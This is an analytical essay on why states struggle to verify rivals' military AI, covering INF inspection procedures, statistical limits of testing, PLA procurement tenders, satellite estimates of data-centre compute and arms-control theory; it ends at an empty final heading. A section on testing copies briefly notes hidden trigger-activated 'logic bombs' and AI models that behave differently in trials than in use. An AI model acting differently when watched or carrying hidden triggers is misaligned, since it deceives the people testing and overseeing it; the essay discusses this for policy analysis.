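# Military AI programmes that other states cannot verify: arms control, crisis stability and procurement decisions

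## What would it mean to verify another state's military AI?

Military AI is machine-learning and related software that armed forces use in weapons, intelligence, planning or command. Militaries around the world are buying it, and their rivals want to know what it does. The United States and the Soviet Union spent about two decades working out how to verify each other's nuclear missile forces. Nobody has yet done the same for military AI, and the term covers such different systems that one method is unlikely to work for all of them. Three simplified cases illustrate the range.

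A drone might fly to an area, search it with a camera and use image-recognition software to pick out vehicles. The same airframe can run software that waits for an operator's consent before the drone attacks, or software that does not. If the software does not wait, the drone is an autonomous weapon, which means that once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Decision-support systems are software that recommends targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who decides. A targeting system of this kind might combine satellite pictures, intercepted calls and drone video into a ranked list from which an officer chooses, but it does not fire weapons itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes programs of roughly this kind that defence contractors have already built. Some assign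 tasks to drones automatically, and some propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Staff at a headquarters feed reports to a command-planning model, which drafts plans and estimates how the opponent will react. The closest real programme that Fujimoto and Benz discuss is the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect information across the American armed services and their allies and use AI to sort and analyse it for commanders. The American strategy behind the programme includes nuclear command and communications.

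### Monitoring, verification and testing

Arms control means limits that states agree to place on building, testing, holding or using weapons. Monitoring is the collection of evidence about whether a rival respects those limits, through satellites, inspections, records or intelligence. Verification is the use of that evidence to judge whether the rival is keeping its commitment.

Judging whether a state has violated a treaty is partly political. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, both assign that judgement to political leaders. Analysts can compare sources to narrow the uncertainty, but some usually remains, and treaty wording can be vague, so somebody in government has to decide whether an ambiguous activity amounts to a violation. The American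 treaties with Moscow had no independent arbiter. Each government reached its own verdict and took its complaints to a joint commission, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*.

In arms control, "verification" refers only to one state judging another. An owner's own checks that a system works as required are testing, which defence ministries call test and evaluation. The terms are easily confused because computer scientists use "verification" to mean checking that software behaves as expected, as *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) points out.

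Test results should inform procurement, the process by which a government sets requirements for military systems, then buys, accepts and fields them. They also matter for crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. Crisis stability can fail without any treaty violation. If a government believes, even wrongly, that a rival's software can find its hidden missiles, it has a reason to fire those missiles before it loses them.

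### Three things a rival may want to know

A rival may want to know whether a system exists and in what numbers, whether the other state is keeping a promised limit on it, or how well it performs. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others.

Even counting missiles was contentious. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the Senate debated the treaty, Senator Jesse Helms cited American defence intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they admitted to. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported his claim and the administration's reply that the Soviet figures fell broadly within the range of American estimates. Drones pose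 a similar counting problem, but they are smaller. A count means much less for a targeting program or a planning model, since an army can install the same software on ten machines or ten thousand.

If two states promise that a human will approve each strike, each could count the other's drones correctly and still not know whether the other is keeping the promise, because, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) observes, a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. The wording of the promise matters as much as access, since the states may disagree about whether an officer who accepts a whole list of targets with one keystroke has approved each strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which capped American and Russian strategic warheads, contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so each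 side declared its own number and the other could not confirm it. Inspectors would likewise be unable to confirm compliance with a pledge of human approval that had no agreed meaning, however much software they could read.

A system's performance is usually a matter for intelligence work rather than treaty compliance, a distinction the Congressional Research Service also draws. Verification covers performance only where the agreement limits it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 restricted changes to the characteristics of missiles, so it also banned each side from withholding flight-test data where that would impede verification. A rule about human approval does not limit performance. A state could follow the rule perfectly while using a targeting system that is wrong half the time, and a rival that verified compliance would learn nothing about the errors, which might matter more than the rule in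 a crisis.

### How much certainty is enough?

No monitoring catches everything, so governments need a standard for what is good enough. Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the INF talks began in 1981 and later advised President Reagan on arms control, proposed an influential one in a speech in December 1987. He argued that a treaty exists to limit an adversary's military capability, so verification is effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), includes the speech. In 1988, Nitze told the Senate that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

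Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and without a right of refusal would offer hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same freedom on American soil. But he argued that a hidden missile would be worth having only if the Soviets flight-tested it, trained troops to use it and maintained bases for it, and that American monitoring would pick up this activity. In testimony that Belcher quoted, Nitze said they could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability".

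The 1970s standard of "adequate verification" had critics on two sides. Officials in Reagan's own administration thought it excused small violations that did political but not military harm. They wanted "effective verification" to catch those as well, although the Congressional Research Service found that the two standards looked much alike in practice. For example, the Soviet Union built a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Podvig and Woolf note that its military significance was doubtful, but the United States pursued the matter forcefully because the breach cast doubt on other Soviet promises. Many analysts had a more basic objection, that early detection is worth little if the government that detects a violation lacks the means or the will to respond.

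To meet Nitze's standard for military AI, a state must notice if a rival removes the requirement for human consent from enough of its drones to matter, which is easier than proving that every drone has it. Noticing in time is harder. A secret missile force takes years to build, whereas an army could in principle remove the requirement with a software update on the eve of an attack, and the violation would become significant almost at once. The rival's exercises may still give some warning, because commanders who had never exercised their drones without human approval would have reason to distrust them in that mode, and large exercises are visible. But commanders could do part of the preparation in simulators, out of sight, and it is unclear how much real flying they would still need.

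### Telling two missiles apart

The INF Treaty is another well-documented case of physical verification. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, a single-warhead missile whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the SS-25 travelled on its launcher in a sealed canister. American negotiators feared that such a canister might conceal an SS-20. This account comes from the official history of the American inspection agency, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, but the history supports only the narrower concern that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

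The treaty did not allow inspectors to open every canister, which would have shown whether each one held a permitted missile. Under its inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also publishes, inspectors had to stay outside a canister that the Soviet side declared to hold a permitted missile, but they could look at it, measure it and use radiation detectors. Nuclear warheads emit fast neutrons, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

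The inspectors needed benchmark readings before they could use that difference. In the summer of 1989 an American team took them at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed that December, sets out the agreed procedure. The inspecting side chose two canisters of each type from nine that the other side presented. The grid beneath each canister had 57 points half a metre apart, with up to 24 more by agreement, and there were further points along the top and at one side. Inspectors had to take two readings at each point, and a third if the higher exceeded the lower by more than 30 per cent.

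At a converted base, inspectors then compared each canister with the benchmark. If the readings differed by no more than 50 per cent, the missile counted as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The procedure also protected the inspected side, which had to be sure that a foreign detector would not collect more than the treaty allowed. The Americans were to bring in three detectors, and the Soviet side would buy one. Thirty days after receiving it, the Soviet side had to say whether inspectors could use that type. It could also partly dismantle the other two without damaging them, and the Americans could then test whether they still worked.

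These inspections could show only whether a canister at a site the inspectors had chosen held a permitted missile. They could not find an SS-20 hidden in a forest or show how accurately an SS-25 would fly. Inspections under two later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START and New START, used the same measurements for a different purpose, according to Sandia Lab News, published by the American laboratory that designed the detectors. Verification also depended on continued access. Inspection rights ended in 2001, and a former American official writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argued that this left the treaty open to violation. The United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned.

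### What the rival does not know and what the owner does not know

The Soviet officers at those bases knew what was in the canisters, and a neutron count could give the Americans the fact they lacked. With military AI, the owner may be in doubt too. Mittelsteadt writes that machine learning can produce software that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher, let alone inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz make a related complaint, that no method comparable to the neutron check can detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur. The owner's doubt and the rival's doubt need different remedies. If a state shared all its code and test records, its rival would know as much as it does, but they might both still understand little about the system. Thorough testing could improve the owner's understanding but would not by itself inform the rival.

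If a state does not know how its own AI will behave, it can also undo an agreement that both sides mean to keep. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain each held back from bombing the other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules are hard to maintain when forces can easily break them by accident. A drone that misidentifies a target could break an agreement in the same way, and the rival would not know whether the strike was intended.

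The table below separates the two kinds of ignorance. "Check" means checking compliance with whatever limit the states have agreed on, and the examples are illustrative. An example's place in the table can change, since an update could alter the boat's behaviour overnight and better testing could make the swarm more predictable. The planning model is the worst case. Lamberth and Scharre say that an adversary probably could not observe a restriction on AI in nuclear command. In 2024 simulations that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, language models acting as national decision-makers sometimes escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict.

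| | Rival can check the limit | Rival cannot check the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner can predict the system** | An uncrewed patrol boat with simple, fixed rules for keeping its distance from other ships, which foreign crews can watch it follow | A drone with conventional, well-tested code that blocks firing until an operator consents; from outside it looks the same without the block |
| **Owner cannot predict the system** | A swarm of small armed drones under learned control software, where the agreement limits only their size and payload | A language model that advises commanders on nuclear options, where the agreement restricts its role |

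## What can a rival see, and what stays hidden?

Suppose two states agree that their armed drones will fire only after an operator consents, and one invites the other's inspectors to examine a drone. The inspectors can measure the airframe, count the missiles and, if the host allows it, open the electronics bay, but they cannot tell from this whether the drone needs consent to fire. Finding a radio doesn't help, since the operator needs a link to watch the video whether or not the drone needs consent. A powerful on-board chip is a better clue, because a drone without one probably cannot recognise targets by itself. But a compliant drone may carry the same chip to suggest targets to its operator.

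The host might then agree to show the software. The consent requirement is probably a short piece of conventional code that holds back the firing command until a signal arrives, and a competent engineer could read it in an afternoon. The inspectors would still have to trust that the program on the screen is the one in the drone, that the other drones at the base run it too, and that the host will not replace it the following week, since an update leaves no mark on the airframe. Mittelsteadt's study, as summarised by its publisher, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes some tools for a first inspection and others for confirming that a system stays compliant afterwards, though all of them need more research.

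The image-recognition model is harder to inspect than the consent code. It consists largely of weights, often millions of numbers set during training, without written rules that an inspector could follow. Inspectors with the weights can test the model on any picture they choose, but they cannot test every possible picture. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions. Most of those are meaningless noise, but the pictures a drone might take in a war, through smoke and at odd angles, are also far too numerous to test.

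This matters even for a promise as simple as requiring a human to approve each attack. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry, the drone loses sight of it behind some trees, and the model then picks out a lorry on the far side. If it is a different lorry, the drone has attacked something that nobody approved, even though the consent code worked as written.

### Why trials of a copy prove little

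The host could go further and give the rival a complete copy of the software to test. Suppose that in each trial the software has an unknown probability p of failing, meaning that it attacks something the operator did not approve. The chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If it does, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value for which that chance is 5 per cent, since any higher failure rate would make n passes even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

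After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rival can put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. An army that flies 2,000 attack missions a day could still average two failures a day within that bound. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million trials without a failure, or 57 years of ten-minute trials run one after another. A single failure among the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to roughly 1 in 630.

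Simulators are much faster, but then the bound applies to the simulated world. The trials also have to be independent. Playing the same video to the software 3,000 times counts as one trial, and 3,000 flights over one desert range are not much better if the software fails in snow or against a decoy that the range does not have. The bound holds only for the conditions the rival tried and the version it received. In a war the enemy will look for conditions nobody tried, and after an update the count, strictly speaking, restarts from zero.

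The failures discussed so far are accidental, but a host that wants to cheat can add a function that stays inactive until a coded message arrives. Random trials would almost certainly never set it off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that security specialists know this trick from malware, where it is called a "logic bomb". Some AI models also behave differently in trials than in use, even though nobody designed them to.

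The same arithmetic applies to the owner, but the owner knows which version it has installed and can collect records from every flight. However, armed forces do not always test as thoroughly as they could.

If trials cannot cover enough cases, an alternative is to look inside the model. Research on mechanistic interpretability tries to break a neural network down into parts and concepts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judged in 2026 that these methods were not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. A method that falls well short of that standard could still help an owner find faults, but treaty inspectors need something close to it, because a host accused of cheating will dispute any finding that experts disagree about. There is no agreed threshold for the inside of a neural network like the one governments set for neutron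 readings from Soviet missile canisters.

### What purchases reveal

Governments can learn much about each other's programmes without visiting a base. The United States publishes detailed defence budgets, and its contractors publicise their partnerships. Help Net Security lists Anduril as working with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An analyst can learn from a budget line or press release what a government or company is working on and sometimes how much it is spending, but not whether the product works.

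China publishes few details of its defence budget beyond the total, so researchers have turned to its tenders, the notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites companies to bid. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers virtual-reality platforms and data collection as well as target recognition, so the 9,000 figure is not a count of AI weapons. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

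Some of the requests are surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought software to forecast political events from news and social media, or tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Many tenders asked for ways to detect American naval forces on and under the sea. The researchers also found many requests for decision-support systems, which they think appeal to the PLA partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. Most budgets were small, and deadlines were often only three to six months. They infer from this that the PLA is experimenting widely and may not expect every project to succeed.

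An American planner cannot tell from the undersea tenders whether the resulting systems can find submarines. Probasco and colleagues state that they do not know whether the proposals led to workable products, whether the PLA adopted them or how well they perform. If anything, a request is weak evidence that the unit lacks the capability, since it is less likely to ask for something it already has. But the dataset leaves out classified documents, which may well cover the most capable systems. Readers also have to take the examples partly on trust, because the tenders are no longer online and the study gives no references to individual ones, though the researchers invite questions about them.

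Contract awards are a little more informative, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier and often what it agreed to pay. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years for an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They counted 1,560 winning organisations and looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts, after grouping subsidiaries with their parent companies. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, but state-owned firms and defence-linked research institutions took eleven of the top fifteen places.

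The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. Either the public notices cover only a small fraction of Chinese military AI, or the PLA was still spending quite modestly on it, and the data cannot show which. McFaul and colleagues say they almost certainly underestimate the full scope.

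The trend is also hard to interpret. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as an increase of 16 per cent, though its counts give 20. Some of the rise could come from more publishing rather than more buying. Comparisons with older work are even riskier. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI contracts, but they came from a different sample of more than 66,000 procurement records, so the difference between 343 and 2,857 does not measure growth.

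More recent reports name particular products. In an October 2025 article carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters said it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run both models for a command system. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarises the committees' findings. They also noted that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, several times, but did not report what was discussed there. The headline claims more than the procurement records show, since the PLA may not yet be using the models it sought servers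 to run.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so a rival can download and test the same base model as the PLA. It still will not know what further training the PLA has given the model, what data the model receives or how much PLA officers rely on its answers.

Requests for hardware are easier to interpret, because the performance of a named chip is public. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that Nvidia chips under American export controls appeared repeatedly. PLA units and academies asked for specific chips 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. These records give some idea of how much computing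 parts of the PLA want, but the choice of chip does not show its intended use, because an A100 can run a targeting model or a payroll system.

### Exercises, wreckage, combat and leaks

An exercise can show that soldiers have a system and practise with it. Homeland Security News Wire's *China's Military AI Logistics* describes Chinese exercises in plateau, border and coastal regions that tried out sensor networks feeding data to AI platforms, which are meant to predict what supplies units will need. It also describes cargo drones and tracked uncrewed vehicles that carry the supplies. An observer can see a cargo drone arrive on time, but it is much harder to tell whether the software predicted the need or a staff officer arranged the delivery the day before. The planners also choose the route, the weather and what the pretend enemy may do, so a smooth exercise is only modest evidence of how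 the system would perform in a war where the enemy jams the network.

Wreckage is better evidence about hardware. Engineers can identify a crashed drone's camera, radio and processor, and the processor limits how large a model the drone could have run. If the memory survives and the owner has not encrypted it, they may recover the software as well. They are then in much the same position as the inspectors with a copy of the software, except that the owner did not choose the copy. They still do not know how typical that drone was, or whether its replacement already runs newer software.

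Combat is the best source on performance, because the conditions are real and the enemy is trying to make the system fail. But an outsider usually sees results rather than causes. If a defending unit jams a drone's radio link and the drone still follows and hits a moving vehicle, the defenders learn that it can steer itself over the last stretch, but not whether an operator approved that target before the link was lost. Compliance with an agreement on human consent would depend on that approval. Causes are even harder to identify with decision-support systems. When an army bombs the wrong building, the software may have recommended it, or an officer may have overruled a correct recommendation.

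Rivals can also study how Ukraine and Israel have used decision-support systems in war. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is almost no battlefield evidence about the programmes that most worry American planners. This may be one reason why analysts put so much effort into studying procurement tenders.

Leaks can reveal what insiders think of their own systems, but the claims in them still need checking. After a transcript from DeepSeek leaked, Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined each of its main technical claims using company disclosures, technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. One was that the Chinese company Meituan had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. An analyst can test a claim like that against known chip output and power use. If a leak showed a general telling colleagues that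 a targeting system was excellent, an analyst would have little to test the claim against, and the general might be wrong.

### Estimating computing power from above

Outsiders can measure data centres better than any other part of an AI programme, because the machines in them give off so much heat. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, covers a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei owns the chips. Epoch estimated that the site had computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its computers used 170 megawatts of power.

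The researchers used satellite images to work out which buildings were running. Spinning fan blades leave coloured smears in the images, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as running. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips at a site from its cooling fans. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. After allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies, they can estimate the power of the computers inside. They divide this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it,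 to get the number of chips. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner had bought by that date. For Horinger, the estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report.

Such figures can be checked against a site's electrical equipment. Xataka reports that Epoch put the capacity of four heavily cooled buildings, three of them already operating, at 286 megawatts. Epoch compared this with the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, but large mistakes do happen. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic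 for a building of that size.

Ben Cottier's report on Horinger, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises, puts the site's capacity at only 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An error of 40 per cent in that estimate, for example from miscounting fans, would not change the main finding that Horinger is much smaller.

It is much less clear what the estimate means for the PLA. Epoch often does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, and the cooling looks the same whether the chips are training a military model or a civilian one. Horinger is also only a small part of China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate estimates of the total, both equivalent to roughly 2.8 million H100 chips, which would make Horinger about 3 per cent of it. ChinaTalk trusts that total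 only to within a factor of ten, because nobody outside knows how many chips smugglers have brought in or how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad.

Computing capacity limits how large a model a country can train and how many copies it can run at once. It has little bearing on whether a drone's much smaller model can tell a tank from a tractor. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as one of several methods that could help monitor future AI agreements.

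### Choosing what to reveal

States deliberately hide some information from their rivals. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study "clandestine capabilities", military capabilities that work only while they are secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, begin with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks. The device deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet announced it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, their later article in the journal *International Security*, explains that if a state reveals a real clandestine capability, its adversary may find a way to blunt it, but if the state keeps quiet, the adversary will underestimate its strength.

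Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have reason to reveal capabilities of this kind, though most earlier scholars thought they had little. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and if they doubt that the adversary can produce countermeasures.

A model might find mobile missile launchers under camouflage nets. Once the rival learns that its nets no longer work, it can move the launchers into tunnels or put out decoys. If the model's owner can also find the launchers by radar, it can do without the model and might decide to let the rival know about it. If the model depends on one habit of the launcher crews, such as how they park their support vehicles, the owner will want to keep it secret, because the crews can change that habit in a day.

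It is not clear whether states have more reason to conceal or reveal military AI overall. Retraining a model is much quicker than building a new submarine, so a state might recover from countermeasures fairly quickly. But retraining requires examples of the rival's new way of hiding, which the rival will try not to supply. Countermeasures can also take little effort, since researchers have repeatedly fooled image-recognition models with small changes to a picture. Where a capability depends on a particular weakness in the rival's behaviour, Green and Long's conditions seem to favour secrecy, but a secret capability is of little use as a deterrent.

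Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, discusses how governments can reveal part of a capability at a time of their choosing. His cases include the American B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft. Aircraft suit this approach because a government can show one to photographers on a runway and keep most of its technical details secret. Software offers less to display. To convince a rival that a model can find the rival's launchers, the owner might have to reveal where some of them had recently been. The rival would then know which hiding places had failed. It might also conclude that the information came from a spy, in which case the owner would have given away part of its advantage without convincing the rival that the model works.

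A demonstration can also help competitors copy the technology. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated this risk in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. The risk is probably greater for software than for submarines, because a competitor that learns an approach works can start on its own version with a small team and rented computers.

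States choose which military AI systems to reveal, and this affects how far anyone should trust the open evidence. They can safely parade systems that still work when everyone knows about them, such as large numbers of cheap drones. They have reason to hide a model that exploits a rival's mistake, so it is unlikely to appear in a public tender. Some of the PLA's published requests do concern very sensitive subjects, and Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA published its requests at least partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Still, the programmes that outsiders can document are probably not a representative sample of those that exist.

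Secrecy also makes it easier to bluff. Physical claims are fairly easy to test. Elon Musk announced that the Colossus 2 data centre had reached one gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The site has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), updated in August, put it at 946 megawatts. Satellite images could not have tested a claim about how well the models inside performed. A government could falsely announce software that tracks every enemy submarine with little risk of exposure in peacetime.

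Rival governments understand this and will discount such announcements. That also hurts an owner whose system works, because rivals cannot tell its true claim from a bluff. In a crisis, the two sides may be bargaining with very different ideas of what the system can do.

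## Is poor verification the reason there is no treaty?

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons or any other kind of military AI. Poor verification is probably a major obstacle to any agreement that would limit how capable military AI can be, because outsiders can see so little of what a rival's software does, and no government wants to give up a weapon that its rival might secretly keep. It explains much less of what happened in Geneva in 2026, when governments discussed autonomous weapons and those that resisted binding rules gave quite different reasons. States have also signed arms control treaties that they had little means of verifying, and have failed to agree on others that inspectors could have checked.

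### Enough access, but not too much

If two states both build up their forces and end up roughly where they started, both would have been better off agreeing not to build up. The usual explanation for such arms races is fear of secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, and argues that states often refuse because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base, and may recruit a spy while there.

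An agreement therefore needs enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman express this in a model in which one state can arm in secret and a rival monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The rival learns of a success immediately and notices a failed attempt with probability τ. S is what the two sides save between them by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the rival can offer the state up to that amount for complying. G, shorthand for a longer term in the paper, is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. An agreement can deter cheating if

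δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ, a number below 1, discounts future gains. The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose, since it forfeits its reward if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the rival notices. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying.

The lowest τ that satisfies this condition is the minimum transparency, τ̲. If the rival's intelligence services cannot reach it on their own, the state has to admit inspectors or open up in some other way. But openness also improves the rival's prospects in a war. Above some level, τ̄ₒ, the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

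τ̲ ≤ τ̄ₒ

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is close to 1, an attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success and costs 0.2, and S is 2. If G is 8, the rival must notice at least 22 per cent of failed attempts, which might be possible with spies and satellites. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that G is 16, the rival must notice 67 per cent. No agreement is then possible if the state can safely allow only enough inspection for the rival to notice half of them. Doubling the chance of success instead of G raises the requirement to 63 per cent. This is discouraging for military AI, because an army can change software quickly.

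Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The proof assumes that enough access would make detection as certain as necessary. That assumption is reasonable for a missile factory but doubtful for a limit on how learned software behaves, because a rival with a complete copy of the software still could not test it in every situation. Military AI may therefore pose a verification problem that their theory leaves out.

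Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. A refusal to open up proves little, because in the model in their appendix, a state without an agreement shuts out monitors to protect its chances in a war, even when everybody knows that it is arming.

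Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers were able to limit battleships because their spies could track the construction of such large ships. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that does not mean the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing weaknesses caused all of that arming. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, though from very different periods.

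### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to assess which technologies make this trade-off severe. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, or how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military activities. With a highly integrated technology, the same access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

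They applied these variables to 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods because the technology had changed. This gave 29 episodes:

| Technology | Episodes | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967; limited long-range missiles from the 1970s |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical plants; failed to agree on a missile freeze in the 1960s |
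| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Limited warships, aircraft and artillery, using their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Agreed no limits on cyber weapons, recent drones or anti-satellite weapons; banned biological weapons without a verification system |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", and technologies can move into or out of it. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and were still launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

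Limits on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, were hard to verify. During talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American forces and civilian uses of space.

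Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, which is probably too generous. One of the 23 is the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles, but governments probably had little reason to want one. Another is the failed missile freeze, but the theory predicts "modest" prospects for agreement on that type of technology, and that prediction fits success about as well as failure. The archival evidence on anti-satellite weapons is more convincing because it shows that negotiators worried about detection and disclosure at the time.

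### Where military AI belongs

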